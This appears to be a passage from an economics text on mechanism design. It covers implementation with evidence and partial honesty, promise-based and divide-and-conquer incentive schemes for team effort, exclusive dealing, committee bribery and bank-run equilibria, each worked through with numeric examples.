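Brown and colleagues tested an obviously strategy-proof mechanism for dividing 20 units between two people, such as hours of tutoring between two teaching assistants. Each person has an ideal amount, and their payoff falls by 1 for every unit above or below it. Under the uniform rule, both get 10 if both want at least 10 or both want at most 10. Otherwise, the person whose ideal is closer to 10 gets their ideal and the other takes the rest. When the designer asks directly for their ideals, honesty is dominant, but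 there are bad equilibria. If one wants 16 and the other 4, honest answers give both their ideal. But if both ask for 10, each gets 10 and neither can change the split alone.

With this direct mechanism, subjects reached the right division about half the time, often without playing dominant strategies. In the obviously strategy-proof version, both subjects start with 10 units, and the split moves one unit at a time in the direction both requested until one of them stops it. Subjects chose the dominant action more often at each step, but they had to choose correctly several times in a row, and the results were no better overall. This version also removed many of the equilibria in which dominated strategies still lead to the right division.

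Brown and colleagues got much better results when they kept the direct mechanism but let each subject see the other's tentative report, and the division it would produce, until time ran out. Subjects could then choose a best reply to the report they saw. They also played dominant strategies more often, perhaps because the other's report could still change. As in the auction, one honest report and one best reply were enough for the right outcome.

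## Hard evidence and a slight preference for honesty

The mechanisms so far assume that agents can lie as easily as they can tell the truth. A worker can call a job hard whether or not it is, so the designer can learn the state only through what agents want. If nobody's preferences differ between two states, every mechanism produces the same game with the same equilibria in both, so no designer can get different outcomes. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, point out that this rules out some everyday goals. A judge may want compensation to match the damage, but whatever the damage, the victim wants more and the culprit wants to pay less.

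Real judges also look at documents, and some people dislike lying even when lying would do them no harm. Either fact can make a message easier to send in one state than in another.

### Evidence that exists in only some states

Let *M*ᵢ(θ) be the set of facts that agent *i* can prove in state θ. He can never prove a falsehood, and he may be able to prove a fact when it is true but not its opposite when that is true. A pianist can prove her skill by playing. Someone who can't play can only make random noises, which prove nothing because a pianist could make them too. Agents can also withhold evidence. Fining everyone who produces none would punish people who have none to produce.

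When preferences are the same in every state, a goal *f* must satisfy a condition that Ben-Porath and Lipman call measurability:

> if *f*(θ) ≠ *f*(θ′), then *M*ᵢ(θ) ≠ *M*ᵢ(θ′) for some agent *i*.

Suppose a firm has polluted a neighbour's land. Both know whether the leak was large or small, and the judge wants the firm to pay 100 if it was large and 20 if it was small. The goal isn't Maskin monotonic, because the parties' preferences over payments never change. But after a large leak the firm has an engineer's report that proves it, and after a small leak no report exists. Measurability therefore holds, although the only party with evidence would rather hide it. A mechanism that Ben-Porath and Lipman adapt from Moore and Repullo works as follows:

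1. The firm says "large" or "small".
2. The neighbour accepts this or challenges it. If he accepts, the firm pays the matching compensation.
3. If he challenges, the firm may produce the report. The compensation still follows its claim, but both parties face extra payments, and the court keeps any surplus.

| | Firm said "large" | Firm said "small" |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm produces the report** | firm pays 90, neighbour pays 90 | firm pays 90, neighbour gets 90 |
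| **Firm produces nothing** | firm pays 91, neighbour gets 90 | firm pays 91, neighbour pays 90 |

A firm that has the report will produce it when challenged, since this saves 1. The neighbour therefore gains 90 by challenging a false claim and loses 90 by challenging a true one. If the firm calls a large leak small, it pays 110 in total instead of 100, so it tells the truth and nobody makes the extra payments.

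The same approach works for any measurable goal with two or more agents, if the designer can impose fines larger than anything an agent could gain from a different outcome. She needs to know how much is at stake, but nothing else about what the agents want. Forgery isn't a problem if it costs anything. A firm that could fake the report for 2 wouldn't do it to save 1, and if faking it cost only 0.50, the judge could reduce the saving to 0.25.

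The judge does rely on the neighbour to know how large the leak was. If the neighbour is only 99 per cent sure, the firm can't always be honest in equilibrium, for the same reason that the buyer couldn't when the seller was unsure of the item's quality. An unexpected challenge could also change the buyer's mind about what the item was worth to him, but it can't change whether the firm has the report. A worse threat is that the firm might destroy the report beforehand, which would leave the judge unable to tell two states apart.

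With three or more agents, Ben-Porath and Lipman can make the payments as small as they like. Each agent names a state and hands over all the evidence they would have if it were the true one. If they all name a false state, either someone lacks evidence the claim requires, or someone has evidence that refutes it and can earn a small reward by presenting it. This version assumes that agents can present all their evidence at once, and it uses an integer game, so it is open to Jackson's objection. Later work such as *Direct implementation with evidence* (2024) studies direct mechanisms, where agents submit only a report and their evidence.

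### Evidence-monotonicity

A goal can also draw on preferences and evidence together. Kartik and Tercieux (2011), in *Implementation with Evidence*, find the condition that replaces Maskin monotonicity for full implementation in Nash equilibrium. Let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *e*, θ) be agent *i*'s payoff in state θ from outcome *a* when he submits evidence *e*, where submitting nothing also counts as evidence. A social choice function *f* is evidence-monotonic if the designer can assign each agent some evidence *e*\*ᵢ(θ) for every state θ, costless for him in that state, such that whenever *f*(θ) ≠ *f*(θ′), some agent *i*, outcome *a* and evidence *e* satisfy

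> *U*ᵢ(*f*(θ), *e*\*ᵢ(θ), θ) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*a*, *e*, θ) and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *e*, θ′) > *U*ᵢ(*f*(θ), *e*\*ᵢ(θ), θ′).

This is Maskin's condition with evidence added to the outcome. The test agent can now object by submitting evidence as well as by asking for a different outcome. The condition is necessary, and it is also sufficient with three or more agents if, at every outcome, at least two of them would prefer something else.

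The judge's goal passes the test. She assigns the report to the large leak and no evidence to the small one. If everyone claims that a small leak was large, the firm can't supply the report. If everyone claims that a large leak was small, the judge can offer to cut the firm's payment from 20 to 15 in return for the report, an offer that only a firm that had a large leak can accept.

That offer is possible only because the firm can be made better off. Suppose the judge wants the firm to pay nothing for a small leak and can't pay it anything. The firm then already has its favourite outcome when everyone says "small", so it can't be given a reason to produce the report. No mechanism can then reach the goal in Nash equilibrium. The sequential mechanism avoids this problem by rewarding the neighbour instead and relying on subgame perfection.

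Limits on how much an agent can prove also matter. To adapt an example from Kartik and Tercieux, suppose only one agent, an expert, can prove anything, and she has time to prove only one of two claims. Whichever claim she proves when both are true, she could also prove if it were the only true one. If preferences are the same whichever claims are true, the designer can't choose an outcome for when both are true that differs from the outcomes for each claim alone. A second expert would solve the problem, since each could prove one claim.

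Some evidence can be produced in every state but takes more effort in some than in others. Suppose an employer wants to hire the ablest applicant and pay her what she produces. Applicants can take a course that is useless for the job but easier for abler people. If the best applicant produces 10 and everyone claims she produces 12, ruling out the false claim requires someone to have a reason to object that they wouldn't have if it were true. But applicants want the same jobs and wages either way, and the course is harder for the less able, so any objection worth making when she produces 10 would also be worth making if she produced 12. The employer's goal is therefore not evidence-monotonic. Kartik and Tercieux require that nobody makes this kind of effort in equilibrium. An employer who lets applicants take the course in equilibrium may achieve more.

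### Agents who lie only when it pays

An aversion to lying can work like costly evidence. If lying bothers an agent even slightly, saying "the job is easy" bothers her less when it is true. Kartik and Tercieux show that every social choice function is evidence-monotonic if, in each state, at least one agent dislikes lying, however slightly.

Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, assume even less. An agent is partially honest if, given the others' messages, she strictly prefers a true report to a false one whenever the truth gives her an outcome at least as good. She would still lie to gain a cent. They prove that with three or more agents, at least one of them partially honest, any goal that satisfies no-veto power can be fully implemented, whether or not it is monotonic.

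Their proof uses Maskin's mechanism with one change: a lone dissenter can never alter the outcome.

Suppose three workers all say that an easy job is hard, which gives them the low quota, worth 8 to each instead of 5. One of them, Ruth, is partially honest. If she says "easy" instead, the other two outvote her and she still gets 8. She loses nothing by telling the truth, so she prefers to, and the shared lie is not an equilibrium. In Maskin's mechanism, a worker needs a better outcome to dissent, but Ruth will dissent without one, so monotonicity no longer matters.

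But Ruth's honesty doesn't get the manager her high quota, because the other two workers still say "hard". The only reason this isn't an equilibrium is that either of those two could make a third, different announcement with a high number, and then choose something even better, such as the low quota with extra pay. Without the integer game, two liars and one honest worker could settle on the wrong quota. Jackson's objection therefore applies to this theorem as much as to Maskin's.

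### Honesty without integer games

Stronger assumptions about honesty remove the need for such a contest. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden show in *Simple mechanisms and preferences for honesty* (2014) that if the designer can punish agents separately, two rounds of eliminating strictly dominated strategies can be enough to implement any social choice function, even with two agents.

Here is a design of this kind for two workers, Ruth and Sam. The manager sets the quota that fits Ruth's report and fines her 4 if Sam's report differs. Sam's report can't change his own quota or pay, so a slight preference for honesty is enough to make him tell the truth. If the job is easy, Ruth then gets 5 by saying so and 8 − 4 = 4 by lying, so she tells the truth too.

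Dutta and Sen have a similar result for three or more agents, all partially honest, who are dividing goods. If everyone reports the same state, they get the shares the designer wants in that state. If one agent dissents, that agent gets the share the others' report gives them, and everyone else gets nothing. If there is any more disagreement, nobody gets anything. No agent's report affects their own share, so telling the truth is strictly dominant for a partially honest agent.

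Neither Sam nor anyone dividing goods under Dutta and Sen's rules has a material stake in their own report, so any other slight motive can be as decisive as honesty. If Ruth has lied, she loses 4 when Sam reports truthfully, so he will cover for her if he cares about her even slightly more than about the truth. In Dutta and Sen's mechanism, a single honest person who breaks a shared lie leaves everyone else with nothing, so mild kindness is a reason to keep up the lie. Mild spite could lead someone to break a shared truth.

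Hitoshi Matsushima, who began this line of research, assumes that every agent suffers a small but definite loss from lying. *Implementation and Preference for Honesty* (Matsushima 2003) showed that, under this assumption, every social choice function is implementable in Nash equilibrium with three or more agents. *Role of honesty in full implementation* (Matsushima 2008) gives mechanisms that need only small fines and don't depend on the details of the setting. As Dutta and Sen describe his 2008 results, a designer who can use lotteries and small fines can implement any social choice function through iterated strict dominance when there are three or more agents, and a similar result holds for agents with private information.

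The sliced mechanism of Abreu and Matsushima suggests why a definite loss from lying helps. If lying in the first report is as bad for a worker as losing 0.10, and the fine is only 0.05, he makes that report honestly without the side deals, so the manager never has to carry out an outcome she doesn't want. With this fine and 100 at stake, she needs more than 2,000 slices. This doesn't work with a worker who is only partially honest in Dutta and Sen's sense, because he would lie to avoid even the smallest fine.

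### Two agents

Dutta and Sen find that with two agents, a slight preference for honesty removes the need for monotonicity, but the designer still needs an outcome for conflicting reports that rewards neither agent for deviating.

Suppose Alice ranks gas first and oil last, Bob ranks oil first and gas last, and the designer accepts either fuel. Oil is Alice's last choice, so in an equilibrium that gives oil, Bob's message must force oil whatever she says. Likewise, in an equilibrium that gives gas, Alice's message must force gas whatever Bob says. If Alice sends the message that forces gas and Bob sends the one that forces oil, the mechanism would have to deliver both, which is impossible. So no mechanism can implement the goal of accepting every Pareto optimal outcome, even if both agents are partially honest. The same is true of any goal that treats the two agents alike and the options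 alike, when the number of options is even and agents may rank them in any strict order.

Honesty still helps when there are two agents. Without it, if the agents may have any strict rankings, the designer can fully implement a Pareto optimal goal only if it is dictatorial. With one partially honest agent, she can implement a goal that lets each agent veto their two worst options out of five and accepts any remaining option that is Pareto optimal. She can also avoid the restriction to dictatorial goals if both agents always like some outcome, such as cancelling both workers' bonuses, less than anything she might want.

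### How much honesty is enough

In Dutta and Sen's integer-game mechanism, the designer doesn't have to know which agent is honest, because the rules treat everyone alike. The design for Ruth and Sam does require the designer to know that Sam is honest.

She doesn't even have to be certain that anyone is honest. Dutta and Sen show that their theorem for three or more agents still holds if one particular agent is partially honest with some positive probability, however small. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Ruth is honest, and everyone plans to say "hard", except that Ruth will tell the truth if she is honest. One of her colleagues can make a different announcement with a very high number. If Ruth is honest, all three announcements differ and he gets his favourite outcome. If not, the other two outvote him and he loses nothing. The theorem assumes that he will act on this expected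 gain, but it is only a thousandth of what he would gain by winning, so a mild dislike of contradicting his colleagues could easily outweigh it.

People may also be honest about some things and not others. In *Treading a fine line*, Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017) test Dutta and Sen's theorem with agents whose standard of honesty covers only the preferences of a subgroup that includes themselves. If Ruth feels bound to tell the truth only about her own preferences, she has no reason to depart from a shared lie that misstates only Sam's.

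Honesty may also depend on the rules. In *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2020) report that institutions meant to deter fraud make people less intrinsically honest. If fines in a mechanism have a similar effect, a designer who adds them to encourage honest reporting could weaken the preference for honesty that her mechanism relies on.

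## Rewards that make joint effort the only equilibrium

In the problems so far, the designer needed information from the agents. Often she already knows that she wants everyone to make an effort, but each agent will do so only if he expects the others to. She can use rewards to remove the equilibria in which agents shirk. The cost depends on whether she can tie the rewards to everyone's actions, to each agent's own action, or only to the team's success.

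### Promises that never come due

Suppose the hunters' village promises 4 to either hunter if he hunts stag while the other hunts hare. A lone stag hunter then gets 4 instead of 0, more than the 3 he would get from a hare. Stag becomes the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunt stag and the village pays nothing. Deposit insurance uses the same idea.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study someone who can't change the rules of a game, forbid actions or fine anyone, but can promise payments that depend on what all the agents do. They assume only that agents avoid dominated strategies. In a finite game, the least she must actually pay to secure a particular outcome *z* is

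> *k*(*z*) = Σᵢ max [*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ)],

where the maximum is over all the strategies *x*ᵢ that agent *i* could choose. In words, she pays each agent what he could gain by deviating alone from *z*. She promises him money only for playing his part in *z*. If the others play their parts too, she owes him exactly his possible gain. If they don't, she promises enough to make his part the best choice anyway, and these larger promises cost nothing because nobody triggers them.

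In the stag hunt, getting one hunter to choose stag and the other hare would cost 4, because the stag hunter could gain 3 by switching and the hare hunter could gain 1. An outcome costs nothing exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, because then nobody can gain by deviating alone. This is also true of bad equilibria. Promising 2 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag makes hare dominant, and the 2 is never paid because both hunters then choose hare.

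Promises can also settle who gets the better deal. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents each choose a fast or a slow server. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and one alone on the slow server gets 4. Sharing a server halves these amounts. There are two equilibria in which the agents use different servers. Suppose someone promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Then the first will always choose fast and the second slow, so neither promise has to be paid.

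The person making the promises must be able to see what each agent did, and the agents must believe that she would pay. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies the theorem to transport operators and notes that cities already commit to such payments in performance-based transit contracts.

The promises also stop being free if anyone makes a mistake. Suppose a hunt needs all 100 hunters, and each accidentally misses 1 per cent of hunts. Someone will be missing from 63 per cent of hunts, and the village will then owe money to everyone who turned up. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, finds a similar weakness in contracts that threaten to change the whole deal if any one agent refuses. If a few replies get lost at random, no single agent in a very large group can expect its reply to change the outcome, so the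 threat no longer deters refusal.

### Paying each agent for his own action

Many contracts depend only on what the person who signs them does. The village might pay a hunter for going after the stag, whether or not the other hunter joins him. It then has to pay, but it doesn't have to pay both hunters. If it offers one of them just over 3, he will hunt stag whatever the other does. The other hunter can predict this and will join him for nothing, because the stag is worth 4 to him and a hare is worth 3. Economists call this method divide and conquer. The village ranks the agents and gives each one enough reason to act if only those ranked before him act. (A tax office that can't pursue everyone can rank its threats in the same way.)

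If the village had to make both hunters the same offer, it would have to pay each just over 3, or just over 6 in total. It would not have to pay anything if it could count on the hunters to choose the better equilibrium.

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies these differences in a general setting where one principal trades with many agents and each trade affects the other agents. Segal examines the effects of prohibiting the principal from steering agents to her preferred equilibrium, and of prohibiting her from offering them different contracts. If agents are more eager to trade when others trade more, both prohibitions reduce total trade because they make it more expensive to get everyone to agree. If agents are less eager to trade when others trade more, the prohibitions have little or no effect. Segal finds that both prohibitions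 typically reduce inefficiency.

Ranked offers can be optimal even for a principal who doesn't expect the worst equilibrium. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan studies games in which one function, called a potential, tracks every agent's gain from changing his action. Some theories predict that agents will choose the actions that maximize the potential, which in the stag hunt means hunting hare. Chan finds a ranked scheme that is optimal under every prediction more pessimistic than this one.

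These schemes assume that the principal can pay everyone whose actions matter. Sometimes she can't, as when outsiders boycott a firm over its pollution. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) is about how she can still guarantee a single outcome in such cases, using contracts that don't depend on what the outsiders do.

### When only the team's success is visible

A manager often sees only whether a project succeeded, not who made an effort. If one worker shirks and the project fails, she can't compensate the other, because she doesn't know which of them shirked, and a payment for failure would reward both. So she can only pay bonuses for success.

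Winter analyses this problem in *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003). Each worker has one task, and the project succeeds only if every task is completed. A worker who makes an effort always completes his task. Suppose effort costs 1 and a worker who shirks completes his task half the time, so each shirker halves the project's chance of success.

If one of two workers expects the other to work, his own effort raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1, so a bonus of 2 is just enough. Suppose the manager offers both a little more, 2.20:

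| | Second works | Second shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **First works** | 1.20, 1.20 | 0.10, 1.10 |
| **First shirks** | 1.10, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.55 |

This is another stag hunt. Both working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking, because a worker who makes an effort alone lowers his payoff from 0.55 to 0.10. When the other shirks, his effort raises the chance of success only from 1/4 to 1/2, so he needs a bonus of more than 4 to work.

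The manager can remove the bad equilibrium by offering one worker a bonus of just over 4, which makes him work whatever his colleague does. The colleague knows this, so a bonus of just over 2 is enough to make him work too. The two bonuses total just over 6, compared with 4 for bonuses that allow joint effort but leave the bad equilibrium in place.

With more workers, someone who expects *j* of the others to shirk can raise the chance of success by (1/2)^(*j*+1) by working, so he needs a bonus of more than 2^(*j*+1). The manager therefore ranks the workers and offers bonuses of just over 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the largest for the worker who must be willing to work even if all the others shirk. For ten workers, the bonuses rise to about 1,024 and total about 2,046, compared with 20 if each worker were offered 2.

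No cheaper set of public bonuses works. If no one is offered more than 1,024, it is an equilibrium for all ten workers to shirk. A worker who is offered more than that will work whatever the others do, but the other nine may still all shirk unless one of them is offered more than 512. The same argument applies to each of the remaining workers in turn. The highest bonus is therefore 512 times the lowest, even though the workers are identical and all make the same effort. Equal bonuses would also remove the bad equilibria, but each would have to exceed 1,024.

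### When unequal pay is necessary

Let *p*(*k*) be the chance of success when *k* people work. The technology has increasing returns if each additional worker raises this chance by more than the one before, so that *p*(*k*+1) − *p*(*k*) rises with *k*. Winter proves that the technology has increasing returns if and only if every cheapest scheme gives each worker a different bonus.

If workers can substitute for one another, equal pay is enough to make joint effort the only equilibrium. Suppose two people look separately for the same fault in a machine, and each finds it half the time if he works and never if he shirks. The chance of success is 0 if neither works, 1/2 if one does and 3/4 if both do. Someone who expects his colleague to work needs a bonus of 4 to work himself. If his colleague shirks, his effort raises the chance of success by 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the same bonus is more than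 enough, and the employer pays nothing extra to rule out other equilibria.

Some technologies fit neither pattern. *Unique Implementation in Team Production* (Wu, 2024) gives an example with three workers, each with an effort cost of 0.50. One worker alone succeeds half the time, two succeed two thirds of the time because they get stuck when they disagree, and three always succeed. Bonuses of 1.50 each make joint effort an equilibrium, but they also allow equilibria in which only one person works. The cheapest bonuses that rule these out are just over 3, 3 and 1.50. Wu shows that making effort the only rationalizable choice can cost more than making it the only Nash equilibrium, but only when success depends on who works and not just on how many.

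Small differences between workers can have large effects on their pay. In lecture slides with the same title as his paper, Winter (2024) considers three workers whose effort costs 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2, with the largest going to the worker with the lowest cost. *Inequality Aversion and the Distribution of Rewards in Organizations* (Gueye, Quérou and Soubeyran, 2021) finds that ranked rewards are more expensive when workers dislike inequality. In its model, a worker's effort also benefits colleagues who already earn more than he does, so he wants compensation for the wider gap. If the principal could choose her favourite equilibrium, inequality aversion would lower rewards instead.

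### Cheaper ways to secure joint effort

The extra pay protects the manager only against workers' mistrust of one another. In the table above, both workers are better off if both work than if both shirk, so they have no reason to agree to shirk. Winter shows that with increasing returns, a bonus of 2 each is enough if we count only equilibria that no group of workers would want to leave together. A manager might also accept some risk. Suppose she offers each of ten workers 3, and each expects the other nine either all to work or all to shirk. Each will work if he thinks the chance that the others all work is more than about two-thirds. This costs her 30, while the full guarantee costs 2,046, so the guarantee makes sense only if she has strong reasons to doubt that her workers trust one another.

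If workers can see one another's effort, the manager can have them act in turn. Suppose the second of two workers has a bonus of just over 2. He will work if the first worked and shirk if the first shirked. The first worker's effort therefore raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 1, so a bonus of just over 1.33 is enough to make him work. The two bonuses total about 3.33, which is less than the 4 needed to make joint effort one possible equilibrium when the workers act simultaneously.

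Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, suggests reorganising the work. Suppose two consultants must prepare an analysis and a report, and the project's chance of success equals the completed share of whichever part is less complete. If each takes one part, the project fails if either shirks. If each does half of both parts, one person working alone still gives the project half its full chance of success. Each person's effort then adds the same amount whether or not the other works, so neither needs extra pay for the risk that the other will shirk. Hatakeyama proves that if a firm can choose freely among a wide class of technologies, the cheapest scheme pays each of *n* workers *n* times the cost of effort. Ten workers with an effort cost of 1 would get 10 each, or 100 in total. But some jobs can't be divided this way, such as those of a surgeon and an anaesthetist.

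### Keeping the bonuses secret

In Winter's model, all workers know one another's bonuses. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) shows that a manager can pay less, and pay identical workers equally, by making private offers that leave the workers unsure of their rank.

Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10. She gives one of the two workers, chosen by a coin toss, a slip with that number, and gives the other a slip with the next number up. Each sees only his own slip, which also states his bonus:

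| Number on the slip | Bonus (just over) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 to 10 | 2.67 |
| 11 | 2 |

A worker with number 1 works whatever his colleague does. A worker with number 2 knows that his colleague is equally likely to have 1 or 3, and that a colleague with 1 will work, so there is at least a 50 per cent chance that his colleague works. His own effort adds 1/2 to the chance of success if the colleague works and 1/4 if not, or at least 3/8 on average, so a bonus of 8/3 (about 2.67) is just enough. A worker with number 3 can reason the same way about a colleague with number 2, and so on. A worker with number 11 knows that his colleague has 10 and will work, so he needs a bonus of only 2.

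The expected total is just over 5.40, compared with 6 for public bonuses. If the manager draws from a longer list, the highest and lowest numbers become rare and the total approaches 5.33. Almost every offer is then about 2.67.

The saving comes from how bonuses depend on workers' beliefs. A worker's bonus must be at least the cost of effort divided by the amount he expects his effort to add to the chance of success. If effort costs 1 and one worker expects to add 1/4 and the other 1/2, their bonuses are 4 and 2, or 3 on average. If both expect to add 3/8, each needs only 2.67. Reassuring a worker who expects little help lowers his bonus by more than making a confident colleague less sure raises the colleague's.

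The same approach works for any number of identical workers when efforts are complementary. If a worker thinks he is equally likely to have any rank, he expects to add

> (1/*n*) × {[*p*(1) − *p*(0)] + [*p*(2) − *p*(1)] + … + [*p*(*n*) − *p*(*n*−1)]} = [*p*(*n*) − *p*(0)]/*n*,

because all the middle terms cancel. With an effort cost of *c*, his bonus is therefore

> *b* = *nc*/[*p*(*n*) − *p*(0)].

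For two workers this gives 2/(1 − 1/4), or 2.67. For ten, it gives about 10.01 each. The totals in Winter's example are:

| Number of workers | Joint effort is one equilibrium | Only equilibrium, public bonuses | Only equilibrium, private bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 | 6 | 5.33 |
| **3** | 6 | 14 | 10.29 |
| **10** | 20 | 2,046 | 100.10 |

Halac and colleagues prove that no scheme of private bonuses can do better, and that paying identical workers unequally would cost the manager more. If effort is harder for some workers than for others, those who find it harder get larger bonuses, but those who find it easier get more relative to their effort. The manager reveals who ranks higher only if the difference in difficulty is large enough.

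This fairness depends on keeping contracts secret. If workers can prove to one another what is in their contracts, the manager can do no better than Winter's public bonuses. A law requiring openness about pay could therefore lead an employer who insists on removing every bad equilibrium to treat identical workers less equally. Halac and colleagues suggest that the need for secrecy may help explain why many American employers forbid staff to discuss their pay.

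The manager must also commit to her lottery. Someone with number 2 works because his colleague may have number 1 and a bonus of 4, but the manager would save money by secretly never issuing that slip. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, study private offers when agents hold passive beliefs, meaning an unexpected offer doesn't change what an agent thinks the others have been offered. They find that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium under these beliefs.

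The workers also have to follow a chain of reasoning like the one in the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism, as Halac and colleagues note. The chain has eleven steps when there are ten numbers to draw from, but only four when there are three. With three numbers, the expected total is 5.56, so the manager still makes two thirds of the possible saving.

She may also know something about the project that the workers don't, such as how much their effort matters. What she tells one worker affects both his effort and what his colleagues expect of him, so the messages to a large team could become very hard to plan. The two-step method that Halac and colleagues published in 2022, described earlier, avoids much of this difficulty because its second step deals with each worker separately.

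### How much a guarantee costs in large teams

Computer scientists have asked how much a principal loses if she judges a contract by its worst equilibrium instead of its best. In *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025), she gives each agent a fixed share of the project's reward and keeps the rest. The paper's main guarantee covers submodular rewards, where each agent's effort adds less when others are doing more, as with the two people looking for a fault.

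Dütting and colleagues consider all coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint behaviour, possibly coordinated, in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. Simple learning methods often lead to such patterns. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a contract whose worst such equilibrium earns the principal at least a constant fraction of what she could earn in the best equilibrium of any contract, and this fraction doesn't shrink as the team grows. The algorithm starts with a contract that has one good equilibrium and scales up the agents' shares until every equilibrium is reasonably good.

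The guarantee fails for a slightly wider class called XOS rewards. A team's rewards are XOS when it could pursue several projects, its members' efforts add up within each one, and it can deliver only the most valuable. For some XOS rewards, no contract can keep every equilibrium within a constant factor of the best one.

The guarantee also doesn't cover Winter's complementary tasks. If a project with ten workers is worth 1,000 to the manager, a bonus of 2 for each worker leaves her with 980 if everyone works, but the public bonuses that guarantee joint effort would cost more than twice the project's value.

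A simpler solution is available if the principal can see whether each agent succeeds at his own task. *Anonymous Contracts* (Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that pay every successful agent the same amount, which may depend on how many succeed. Suppose each success is worth 1 to the principal, and she pays about 0.50 to an agent who succeeds alone and nothing if both succeed. One agent has a 2 per cent chance of success at a cost of 0.01, and the other has a 99 per cent chance at a cost of 0.495. Each is willing to work only if the other doesn't, so there are two equilibria. The principal expects 0.495 in the equilibrium where the able agent works and 0.01 in the other. With more extreme numbers, the ratio between these two payoffs can be as large as we like.

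A flat payment per success, whatever the others achieve, removes this problem. An agent then works if the payment exceeds his cost divided by his chance of success, regardless of what the others do. Brüstle and colleagues prove that such a contract has only one pure equilibrium, apart from ties. But the principal must pay everyone the rate that her most expensive agent requires. If two agents each succeed half the time, at costs of 0.10 and 0.01, she could pay them 0.20 and 0.02 per success under separate contracts. Under a flat rate, she must pay both 0.20.

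### Buying off customers and committees

The methods that secure joint effort can also secure outcomes that hurt the agents. Segal (1999) describes a model of exclusive dealing based on work by Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley, and by Segal and Michael Whinston. A monopolist asks buyers to sign contracts that forbid buying from a rival. If enough buyers sign, the rival can't cover its costs and stays out of the market.

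Suppose there are three buyers. Competition would save each of them 10, while the monopolist earns 8 from each buyer who has no alternative. The rival will certainly enter if nobody signs, has a 50 per cent chance of entering if one buyer signs, and stays out if two or more do. The monopolist makes these offers:

- **First buyer:** just over 10. He signs whatever the others do, because he could never gain more than 10 from competition.
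- **Second buyer:** just over 5. He knows that the first will sign, so competition is now worth at most 5 to him.
- **Third buyer:** nothing. Once the other two have signed, the rival won't enter, and he has no way to change that.

The monopolist pays 15 and earns 24, so she makes a profit of 9, whereas under competition she would have made none. The buyers together lose 30 and receive 15. The second and third buyers would have been better off if everyone had refused, but the first gains slightly, so he signs.

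Segal's two prohibitions both matter here. If the monopolist had to make every buyer the same offer, she would need to pay each just over 10 to rule out a joint refusal, or just over 30 in total, which is more than the 24 she would earn. But if she could steer the buyers to her preferred equilibrium, she could offer each a cent. A buyer who expects the other two to sign gains nothing by refusing, so all three might sign.

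Bribes can be cheaper still, because a briber can use promises that never come due. Suppose a committee of three votes on a project that would cost each member 10. All three would like to reject it, but a unanimous vote in favour is an equilibrium, since no single member can change the result. A briber makes each member this offer:

- If you vote yes and exactly one of the others does too, I will pay you 11.
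- If you vote yes and both of the others vote no, I will pay you 1.
- If all three of you vote yes, I will pay you nothing.

If the others split, a yes vote passes the project and leaves the member with 11 − 10 = 1 instead of 0. If both others vote no, the project fails, but voting yes still earns the member 1. If both vote yes, the member's vote makes no difference. Voting yes is therefore a dominant strategy, so all three vote yes, the project passes, and the briber pays nothing. If the briber also promises each member a cent after a unanimous yes vote, voting yes is strictly better in every case.

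The briber needs the same two things as the village that promised to compensate a lone stag hunter. The members have to believe that he would pay, although no court would enforce a bribe. He also has to know how each of them voted, which a secret ballot prevents.

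## Deposit insurance and other guarantees against runs

Deposit insurance relies on the same idea as the village's promise to a lone stag hunter. It guarantees depositors their money even if everyone else empties the bank, so they have no reason to withdraw first. The standard model of bank runs is in Diamond and Dybvig (2000), *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, a reprint of their 1983 article. They show that an ordinary deposit contract has several equilibria, one of which is a bank run.

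### A sound bank that can still fail

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, works through the model with 100 depositors who each put 1 into a bank. The bank buys an asset that is worth 1 if sold early and 2 if held until later. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early and have no use for it afterwards, while the other 75 can wait. Nobody knows beforehand which group they will be in, and the bank can't check which group a depositor belongs to.

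The bank offers 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about 1.81 to anyone who waits. People who held the asset themselves would get 1 early or 2 later, which is slightly more on average (1.75 instead of 1.68). But cautious depositors prefer the bank's offer because it gives them more if they need the money early.

If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells 32 units of the asset to pay them. The other 68 units grow to 136, which gives each of the 75 others 1.81. Waiting is better than taking 1.28, so this is an equilibrium. A patient depositor's choice changes if he expects more people to withdraw:

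| Others who withdraw early | What he gets by waiting |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 1.44 |
| 56 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 0 |

If a share *f* of the depositors withdraw, running pays when

> 2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*) < 1.28, or *f* > 0.5625.

If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can pay only 78 people in full, and a depositor who waits gets nothing. Running is then a best reply, so the run is also an equilibrium. The depositors share 100 instead of 168, even though the asset was sound.

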